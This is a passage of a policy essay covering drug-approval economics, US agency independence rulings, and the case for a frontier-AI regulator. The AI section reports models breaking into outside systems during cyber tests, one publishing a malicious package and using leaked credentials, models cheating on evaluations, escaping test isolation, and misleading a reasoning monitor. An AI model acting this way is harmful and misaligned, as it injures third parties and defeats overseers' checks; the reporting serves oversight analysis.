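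Other economists soon challenged the analysis, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a comment in the same journal. The analysis is stronger in its estimate of the decline in new drugs, although that estimate rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. A comparison with Britain also suggests a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

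The claim that few of the missing drugs were useless is much weaker, because it relies on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work. Many patients recover even if the drug does nothing, and Seidman points out that doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. So steady sales could mean either that a drug worked or that nobody could tell it didn't.

The evidence from expert evaluations is more mixed. In the American Medical Association evaluations that Peltzman checked, 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 had no established benefit, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought this difference too uncertain to rely on, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067), but it is what one would expect if the amendments were working. The FDA later reviewed the effectiveness of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051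 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman's main analysis excluded, but so many failures make it hard to believe that the market had been removing useless medicines.

The 1973 article also left out safety, which Peltzman addressed in a longer study by comparing the cost of an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the cost of delaying major advances. Seidman calls that comparison highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the amendments prevented. The 5–10% figure therefore estimates the cost of requiring proof of effectiveness, not the overall value of premarket approval.

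Critics of the FDA also often point to later cost increases. A 1985 article from the free-market Cato Institute reports that developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s. Regulation was probably part of the reason. But Javorsky notes that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. One law is unlikely to have been the main cause of such a long decline.

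### Faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Approval times fell. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) cites a 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues that found large gains for patients and companies, with minimal loss of safety. This suggests that part of the earlier delay came from applications waiting for a reviewer. Hiring more reviewers can reduce this delay without lowering the standard of proof.

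Review deadlines may also make approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Faster reviews could still save lives on average, even if a rush before the deadline lets some dangerous drugs through.

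Delay is hardest to defend for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that patients have used for years. A 1984 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each application, but by 2015 the median approval took 42 months. Approvals rose from 54 a month to 73 after the agency and Congress made generics a higher priority in 2017. Mulligan estimates that the benefits of extra competition outweighed the reduced incentive to invent new drugs. Prices fell at about the same time, but other causes must have contributed, because prices fell faster after 2019, when approvals had slowed again.

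Mulligan's other example is the COVID-19 vaccines. They were authorised in late 2020, far faster than usual, after trials involving tens of thousands of people. Mulligan calculates that this speed had unprecedented net benefits. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to untested remedies, so a delay can expose them to the danger that the review is meant to prevent.

### When harm is irreversible

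A death is irreversible whether a bad drug caused it or a good drug came too late. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution only when a release would cause harm that continues or grows after people discover it.

In the invented example, suppose a harmful drug kills 600 people a year. If doctors take two years to notice and the government then withdraws it, 1,200 people die, which is below the threshold of 2,250, so the two-year review isn't worthwhile. If doctors take five years to notice, 3,000 people die and the review is worthwhile. It is also worthwhile if doctors notice quickly but the drug has already started a slow disease in people who took it. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, about four years before the reports of birth defects, so a long delay in noticing harm is realistic.

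Waiting is more valuable in such cases because a regulator can end a delay at any time but may be unable to undo a release. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". That benefit depends on learning something during the delay. If two more years of tests would not reveal the danger, patients wait and nobody is safer, unless the regulator is prepared to refuse the product.

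A very small chance of an enormous disaster can also determine whether a review justifies the delay. Suppose the review would stop one drug with a 1% chance of killing two million people. Stopping it would save an expected 20,000 lives, more than the 18,000 lost to the delay. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected saving would be only 2,000 lives. No regulator could use past experience to distinguish between those probabilities for a new kind of product, so the decision would depend heavily on judgement.

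Medicines have the advantage that companies can test them in stages. A drug that proves dangerous in Phase 1 has usually reached only a few dozen people, and it can't spread to anyone else. A small trial offers much less protection when the product can spread by itself, as a live virus can, because even the first release may be irreversible.

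## Independence and legal authority: who controls the regulator

Unelected agency officials who can keep a medicine off the market have a great deal of power. Defenders of American agencies long argued that some regulators should make such decisions without taking orders from the president. Since 2024, the Supreme Court has rejected much of the law that grew out of that argument.

### Landis's case for agencies

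James Landis helped design the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and served on three federal commissions. His 1938 lectures at Yale became *The Administrative Process*, the best-known defence of agencies.

Landis thought that regulating an industry was more like managing a business than judging a dispute, because somebody has to plan ahead, notice problems and correct them. No company would split that work between three bodies modelled on a legislature, an executive and a court, and Landis saw no reason for a government to do so. He therefore thought that a single agency with full-time specialist staff should make the rules, apply them and enforce them.

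Landis also wanted agencies to be independent. *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar, 2015) describes him as deeply sceptical of democratic politics. He complained that professionals in ordinary departments had sometimes suffered "at the hands of political superiors", and thought expertise would grow better at a distance from politicians. According to Gordon, in *Landis, James M. (1899–1964)*, he worried less about agencies abusing their power than about lethargic enforcement, which he saw as the real danger.

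An independent regulator's protection from dismissal lasts only until the end of a term, so an industry can still lobby over who gets the next one. As chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1940s, Landis tried to block airline expansion and opposed subsidies. The airlines campaigned against his reappointment, and President Truman declined to renominate him.

Landis (1960) reviewed the agencies for President-elect Kennedy and listed delay, cost, personnel and ethical conduct among their problems. By then, Cuéllar writes, Landis had come to favour a larger role for the president.

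### The accountability objection

In 1937 a committee appointed by President Roosevelt called the independent commissions a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government". Critics have since raised several different complaints, and Congress and the courts have created controls to address them.

Some critics complain that an agency with combined powers has no outside check. It writes a rule, accuses a firm of breaking it and then decides whether the firm is guilty. Parliament took a similar combination of powers away from Britain's factory inspectors in 1844. Congress instead separated the staff within each agency through the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not help decide it, and a separate hearing officer usually takes the evidence. But the commissioners who approve a prosecution can still make the final decision.

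Critics also say that unelected officials have no mandate to make policy. Defenders usually answer that the president nominates commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and Congress sets their budget and can rewrite their statute. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls these controls "remote, indirect, and incomplete". Michaels, in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, replies that agencies also have internal checks, because political appointees, an independent civil service and outside groups restrain one another. This reply is convincing only if civil servants can disagree with the appointees without losing their jobs.

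The third complaint is that insulation from politics protects bad decisions as well as good ones. Judicial review partly addresses this, but a court can seldom make a passive agency act. Independence from the president also doesn't remove political pressure. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court argued that independent agencies often become more obedient to Congress instead. Huntington's account of how the Interstate Commerce Commission relied on the railroads to defend it in Congress supports that claim.

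Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in the same case, replied that presidents already had plenty of influence. They usually chose the chair and could use the budget process to shape policy. The FTC had changed its priorities under each recent president. This suggests that "headless" was an exaggeration, but also that the commissions were less independent than Landis had hoped.

### Who can dismiss a regulator

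In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously held that President Roosevelt could not dismiss an FTC commissioner, whom a statute protected from dismissal at will, over policy. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, it had ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster at will. The Court distinguished the two cases in 1935 by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that the commission mainly helped Congress and the courts.

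Congress then created many more commissions, whose members could outlast the president who appointed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains that judges at first applied the 1935 decision broadly but later narrowed it. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court refused to extend it to an agency with a single director.

The question came back in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* has three main steps:

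1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president.
2. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them.
3. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues for penalties.

Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame when an agency uses its power badly. The argument is fair for major policy questions but weaker for technical decisions, since few people choose a president based on how a commission licenses reactors.

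Sotomayor cited the practice that began in 1887 and also answered that the Constitution does not mention a general power to dismiss officials at will. She also thought the other safeguards would fail without protection from such dismissal. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five members may come from one party, but a president who can dismiss every member of the other party can easily get around that limit. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

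Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of the dissent's concern. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought the president would not control them. The president now controls the agencies, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto and take back powers it granted by simple majorities.

The dissent names several safety regulators that the ruling will probably affect, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board. Michigan Public reports that Trump had already dismissed Democratic members of other agencies, which handle issues such as workplace discrimination and unsafe toys.

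But many American safety regulators never had this protection. Presidents could always dismiss the heads of the FDA and OSHA. Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the market, was a staff medical officer at the FDA. At agencies like these, job security may matter more for ordinary staff than for leaders.

The law on dismissing agency staff is now uncertain. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) says that the decision does not directly cover lower-ranking officers or civil servants but "opens the door" to arguments that presidents may dismiss them too. *A President Unbound*, a critical essay from the California Law Review, discusses the damage to *Morrison v. Olson*, a 1988 decision that approved job protection for a lower-ranking officer. Gorsuch pointed to a 2026 regulation that lets the government remove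 normal civil-service protection from "tens of thousands" more jobs. The regulation applies to positions that shape policy, so it need not include a scientist who reviews drug trials, but it could if a president defines policy work broadly.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

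In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court kept Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. The immediate reason was procedural. The five-justice majority held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. Trump's social media post telling her to resign did not meet that standard. The Court did not decide whether he had good cause to remove her.

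The majority also said that the governors' protection was constitutional because the Federal Reserve followed in the tradition of the early national banks. Congress had chartered those banks in 1791 and 1816 without giving the president control over them, and Alexander Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage confidence in such a bank.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the Federal Reserve is an exception because it does not exercise executive power. Jones Day reads the ruling as resting on historical tradition. That reading fits the opinion better, because the Federal Reserve can obtain penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Court treated a similar power as executive when the FTC held it. Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference should protect only monetary policy, and the majority answered only by citing the history.

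Congress probably can't use this exception to protect a safety regulator. In a footnote, the Court refused to endorse giving the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

### Who interprets the statute

Agencies also lost some of their authority to interpret the statutes they administer. The older rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over air pollution permits. The Clean Air Act required a permit for a new or modified "stationary source" but did not say whether that meant each piece of equipment or a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency chose the whole plant, which let companies add equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise.

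The Supreme Court set out a two-step test for how far judges should accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. If Congress had clearly settled the point, judges had to follow the statute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency. An agency could therefore apply an old law to a new problem without persuading a judge that its reading was the best one. It could also change its reading when a new president took office.

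Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) found that, in federal appeals from 2003 to 2013, agencies won about 77% of disputes in which judges applied *Chevron* and about 39% of those in which judges interpreted the statute independently. The gap may overstate the rule's effect, because judges could have been more willing to apply *Chevron* when the agency already had a strong case.

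The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), again by six votes to three. Herring fishermen had objected to a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The statute allowed observers but did not clearly require the fishermen to pay for them. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may consider the agency's view. It did not decide who should pay for the observers.

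Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a particular term or require "appropriate" precautions. Judges then decide where the discretion ends and whether the agency has used it reasonably. The change matters most for old statutes and new technologies, where Congress never considered the question. A regulator of a fast-changing industry now needs a statute that clearly states which decisions it can make.

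### Who decides on a penalty

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned an agency's power to fine people without going to court. The SEC had accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors, heard the case itself and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The question was whether Jarkesy had a constitutional right to a jury.

The Court said yes, by six votes to three, because the SEC's claim resembled the traditional legal claim of fraud and the penalty was meant to punish. The SEC must now take such cases to federal court, where they move more slowly and jurors with no special knowledge of finance decide the facts. The founders of the early railroad commissions set them up partly to avoid juries, so the decision reverses some of what they achieved.

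It is unclear how far *Jarkesy* extends to safety agencies. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let OSHA impose fines without a jury, because Congress had created new duties unlike anything in the older law. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision, but Gorsuch has made clear that he doubts such arrangements. Refusing a licence is much less open to this challenge than imposing a fine, because the agency isn't punishing anybody.

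### How much power Congress can delegate

Agencies won the case that threatened them most, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect contributions from telecommunications companies but had set no maximum. The challengers argued that this gave an agency Congress's power to tax.

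The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It applied a long-standing test under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, meaning a general policy and some limits. The statute met this test because it specified whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it should support. The Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power in only one year, 1935, and it issued one of those decisions on the same day as *Humphrey's Executor*.

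In practice, a new agency can still have wide powers to write rules. But under the "major questions doctrine", which the Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of exceptional economic or political importance. An agency for a powerful new technology might need to make such decisions often. Gorsuch wants the Court to go further and limit delegation itself, and he argues that the case for doing so is stronger now that the president controls the agencies.

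### A British comparison

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has more independence in enforcing rules than in making them. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, ministers can give it general directions, but they may not tell it how to enforce the law in a particular case, so inspectors decide whether to prosecute a firm. The HSE can propose regulations, but a minister has to make them.

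This arrangement avoids some of the problems with the American commissions. The people who write the rules are accountable to Parliament, and a company can't legally escape prosecution by persuading a minister to call off the inspectors. A similar American law would be harder to rely on after *Slaughter*, because a president who couldn't openly direct a case might still dismiss the official in charge of it.

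British law does not protect a regulator's independence from Parliament. No court can strike down an Act for giving a regulator too much independence or too little, and a government with a majority can change the HSE's powers by passing a statute.

Ministers can also apply pressure without changing the law. In January 2025 they pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, because they wanted the regulator to do more for economic growth. They replaced him temporarily with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business.

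### Do insulated regulators decide better?

The most familiar evidence comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Countries with more independent banks had lower inflation on average, and their growth and employment were not visibly worse. But the correlation doesn't show how much difference independence made, because a public that dislikes inflation may both create an independent bank and vote for governments that keep prices stable.

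Electricity regulation is closer to the work of a safety agency. John Cubbin and Jon Stern (2006) studied 28 developing countries and scored each country's regulatory system, partly on whether the regulator was separate from a ministry and had its own funding. Countries with better scores went on to build more generating capacity per person. Investors may be more willing to build a power station if they don't expect a minister to cut prices before the next election. But the score also covered other features, so the study can't isolate the effect of independence.

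The evidence from American states is more complicated. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) found that electricity prices were lower where voters elected the regulators than where politicians appointed them. Clare Leaver (2009) found that regulators with longer terms reviewed prices more often and that households in their states paid less. Longer terms may help regulators face criticism from companies, while elections make them pay attention to customers. Neither study shows whether the lower prices reduced maintenance or investment.

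No comparable study measures whether protection from dismissal makes a safety regulator more effective. The effect is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and agencies differ in many other ways. The cases already described don't favour either structure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members were protected, let the damaged Davis-Besse reactor keep running, and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose head the president could dismiss, failed to understand the 737 MAX. Each agency relied too much on the company it was regulating, and protection from dismissal does not solve that problem.

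There is still a reasonable case for some insulation. Strict safety decisions often impose immediate costs on a politically important company, while the benefits come later or go unnoticed. A president facing an election may give too much weight to the costs. This argument is stronger for protecting individual approvals and prosecutions than for protecting all of an agency's policy.

### What a new US agency can no longer have

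Landis wanted one expert body that could make, apply and enforce rules independently of the president. Congress can still create much of what he wanted, but agencies have lost most of their independence from the president.

| Feature | Can Congress still provide it? |
|---|---|
| Leaders whom the president can't dismiss at will | No, if the agency exercises executive power |
| Several members with long, overlapping terms | Yes, but the president can end a term early |
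| The final say on an ambiguous statute | No, though Congress can expressly leave particular decisions to the agency |
| Power to fine firms without a jury | Not for claims like fraud, and possibly still for breaches of new safety duties |
| Broad power to make rules | Yes, if the statute sets a policy and limits, and clearly authorises the most important decisions |
| Specialist staff, inspections and approval before sale | Yes, though the president's power over staff is unsettled |

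Congress might be able to give more independence to a body that only investigates accidents and reports on them, without writing rules or bringing cases. The majority in *Slaughter* said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. But the dissenting justices expect even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, to lose its legal protection, so nobody can be sure until a court decides such a case.

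## Whether these features suit advanced AI

Congress could still give a new agency specialist staff, inspectors and the power to approve products before sale. The case for creating one for advanced AI rests on five premises:

1. Courts would act too late to prevent the worst harms.
2. A regulator can learn enough about AI systems to judge them.
3. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour before a system's release.
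4. The field is bounded enough for one agency to cover.
5. The agency can revise its rules fast enough.

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer trains such a model on huge amounts of data, which produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

### Proposals for an AI agency

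Lawyers were proposing AI agencies before today's models existed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems but would face strict liability for any harm, while makers of certified systems would have more limited liability. Andrew Tutt went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), proposing an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, focuses on the most capable models and recommends safety standards, reports to the government and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

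More recent work draws on particular agencies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Those who wrote about domestic safety rules were quite optimistic that governments could adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. The middle column of this table lists what Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest taking from three American regulators.

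| Regulator | What an AI agency could borrow | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| FDA (medicines) | Review at each stage of development, then monitoring after release | A drug doesn't act differently because someone is testing it |
| FAA (aircraft) | Separate approval of the design and of production | Engineers understand an aircraft's parts far better than anyone understands a model's weights |
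| NRC (nuclear reactors) | A permit to build, a licence to operate and compulsory safety features | Reactors need scarce physical materials, but copying weights costs almost nothing |

### Harm that courts would miss

Shavell's reasons for preferring regulation to lawsuits apply to some AI risks. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the developer could not pay damages for all the deaths. Victims may also be unable to tell who harmed them.

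A recent case illustrates the second problem. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, had missed it. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The victims of the January break-in could not have sued anyone for seven months unless they had traced it themselves.

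Liability still suits many everyday harms, where the victim knows which product was responsible and the company can pay. Some researchers want to strengthen it by copying nuclear liability law. Hatz writes that this law often makes the plant's operator responsible, limits the total liability and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A similar law for AI would help victims get paid, but it would give developers little financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit.

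Mark and Scher add that governments usually act only after a catastrophe. Congress, for example, created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting for an equivalent AI disaster may be too late. That depends on whether society can recover from the first serious accident. The break-ins of 2026 were small enough to serve as a warning, but such a warning isn't guaranteed. Their argument is sound for very large or untraceable harms, but much weaker for ordinary ones.

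### What a government tester has learned

The best evidence that a government body can understand frontier models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests how well models can attack computer networks by giving them a goal on a "cyber range", a simulated network with security weaknesses, and leaving them to work alone.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

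AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

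People who can build such a test and find such a sharp difference between models clearly know a lot about what they regulate or might one day regulate. They have also looked for faults in their own methods. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that models can solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power, so a low score may just reflect a limit on computing power.

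But AISI's knowledge goes out of date quickly. It had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Once a model succeeds every time, the test can't measure how much better the next one is. Zero Energy was also easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because it had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, but not how safe the public versions are.

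A government can also cause harm when it tests AI. In one AISI exercise, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The exercise tested seven models on two ranges over 122 runs, by AISI's count. OpenAI says AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to make the conditions more realistic.

### Finding enough staff

Most people who understand frontier models work for a handful of companies, so critics doubt that an agency could hire enough of them. AISI has hired such people on a small scale. Early in 2024 it reported that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and by May its technical team had more than 30 researchers. But AISI tests only some frontier models, and supervising every frontier developer would be a much bigger job.

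*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes two ways agencies can get more from limited staff without depending on the companies they regulate. The NRC has resident inspectors who work at nuclear plants but report to its regional offices. The FDA consults committees of outside experts, who must follow strict rules on conflicts of interest. Hatz describes a third option, in which private auditors check companies' management and security while a public body does the most safety-critical tests.

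This would save staff, but as the 737 MAX case showed, the agency would still need enough of its own experts to decide which tests to keep. AISI's example suggests that a government could hire them, at least for a few well-defined dangers such as hacking.

### Testing before release

Measuring what a model can do is easier than predicting what it will do. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the exercises connected.

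In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

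Anthropic had audited the model before release, but the audit "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The auditors had never given the model an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

Anthropic has since built such a replica. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so it is unclear how well the 30% figure predicts their behavior on the real internet. These are also Anthropic's findings about its own products, although METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate.

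The problem may get worse as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that laws can address commercial secrecy by making companies disclose their methods, but that disclosure is much less useful when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Rost bases this partly on ratings of six existing ways of governing AI. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and the most capable systems in the sample also had some of the weakest oversight, so the comparison can't separate the effects of capability from those of weak oversight. Rost offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

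These incidents happened in the kind of tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, so an agency that used its approval powers only at release would have acted too late. Drug law addresses this problem by having the FDA supervise trials as well as sales.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. An inspector could check a test network's isolation much more easily than a model's intentions, just as steamboat inspectors could pressure-test a boiler without knowing exactly why boilers exploded. But isolation can fail, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

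An agency could also require monitoring. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about being in a simulation misled the monitor.

Testing can find some dangerous abilities before release, but it can't yet establish that a model will behave well. An agency that treated a passed test as proof of safety would be making a serious mistake.

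### One agency for a general-purpose technology

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, once thought AI was too widespread for a single agency to regulate. In the Brookings essay *History's message about regulating AI*, he argued that governments should regulate a technology's effects instead of the technology itself, and that AI would have effects everywhere. He cited railways as a precedent, saying that governments regulated rates and worker safety but not tracks and switches.

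The history doesn't support such a clear rule, because governments have often regulated the technology itself when a single failure could kill many people. British inspectors approved new railway lines, and the 1852 US steamboat law limited boiler pressure. Drug and aviation regulators approve formulas and designs.

Wheeler later supported a specialist federal agency for digital platforms and AI in the Brookings commentary *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. The agency would match its rules to the risk, since AI that helps with online games needs much less oversight than AI that affects national security.

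Splitting the work between existing agencies and a new one is a good reply to the objection that AI is too broad for one agency to regulate. Existing agencies would continue to regulate AI in their own fields. The FDA, for example, had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025, according to Rost. The new agency would cover only the companies that train frontier models, because a dangerous ability in the underlying model could appear in any product that uses it. This would require a workable legal definition of a frontier model.

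### The thresholds in California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to write such a definition in Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks and keep the ability to shut the models down. The state's Government Operations Agency and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen these requirements.

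*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains that a model had to meet two conditions to be covered. Its training had to take more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. If C is the number of calculations, T the computing threshold and p the price of one calculation, the bill covered a model only when

C > T and p × C > $100 million

The real threshold was therefore T or $100 million ÷ p, whichever was larger. From 2027 the agency could have changed T but not the $100 million. This mattered because computing was getting cheaper, which raised $100 million ÷ p. The table uses cost projections from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the last two rows are calculated from the formula.

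| | 2024 | 2029 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10²⁶ calculations | $155 million | $31 million |
| Calculations that $100 million would buy | 0.65 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Size above which the bill would cover a model, with T at 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

Suppose that in 2029 the agency decided that models trained with 10²⁶ calculations were dangerous. Lowering T would not bring them back under regulation, because the cost condition would still exempt every model trained with fewer than 3.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. Raising T would only exempt more models. Britain's motor-car law of 1896 had the opposite fault, since officials could not relax it by raising the maximum speed.

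Some early evidence suggests that costs fell faster than projected. Anthropic reportedly trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ calculations for a few tens of millions of dollars, though that figure is second-hand. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used about 3% of the computing set as the bill's threshold and cost a reported $6.3 million. R1 still beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one test of general ability.

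The cost condition would probably still have covered the leading models if their developers kept spending more on each one. It would have missed later models that had the same abilities but cost less to develop, even though any dangerous abilities would be no safer in a cheaper model.

An earlier draft also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause under pressure from technology companies. Performance is closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but before training begins, it is harder for developers to predict than the amount of computing they will buy. A law could use the amount of computing to decide which developers have to report and run tests, then use the test results to decide which ones need stricter controls.

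In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, had argued that such models were essentially impossible to regulate.

### The steamboat argument

Lindsey compares SB 1047 with the 1838 steamboat law, which also left important details for later. Lindsey concludes that AI laws need precise drafting, central oversight and rules for how people use the technology as well as how companies build it. The steamboat record supports central oversight and controls on use, such as pilot licences and passenger limits.

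The case for putting the details in the statute is weaker, because the 1852 Act relied on a rule-making board as well as more detailed requirements. SB 1047 would have set up a similar body, and legislators themselves had set the detail most likely to cause trouble. The bill needed a precise aim and clear powers, including the power to raise or lower both thresholds.

### The pace of rules and the pace of AI

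Wheeler's Brookings commentary calls oversight systems from the industrial era "no match for the AI revolution". The recent pace of AI progress gives some support to that view. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, although people could solve all of its environments. By November, about eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup. An important US rule takes about four years on average to make.

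AISI has a more useful measure for a regulator, which is how long a person would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months.

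At the faster rate, the tasks would become about three times longer in eight months and more than 1,000 times longer in four years. A trend measured over little more than a year may not last that long. AISI also calls such measures inexact, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly.

Procedure causes part of the delay in rulemaking. Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for each of the two White House reviews of a rule, on top of the time for public comment. If the agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions, it also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. They say this approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

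Congress could exempt an AI agency from these procedures. Agencies can also use the good-cause exception to public comment, as American aviation and transport security officials did in 2003 for a rule on pilots who might be security risks. A court upheld that decision. But skipping comment removes a chance to find mistakes, which is a considerable loss when officials know little about the technology.

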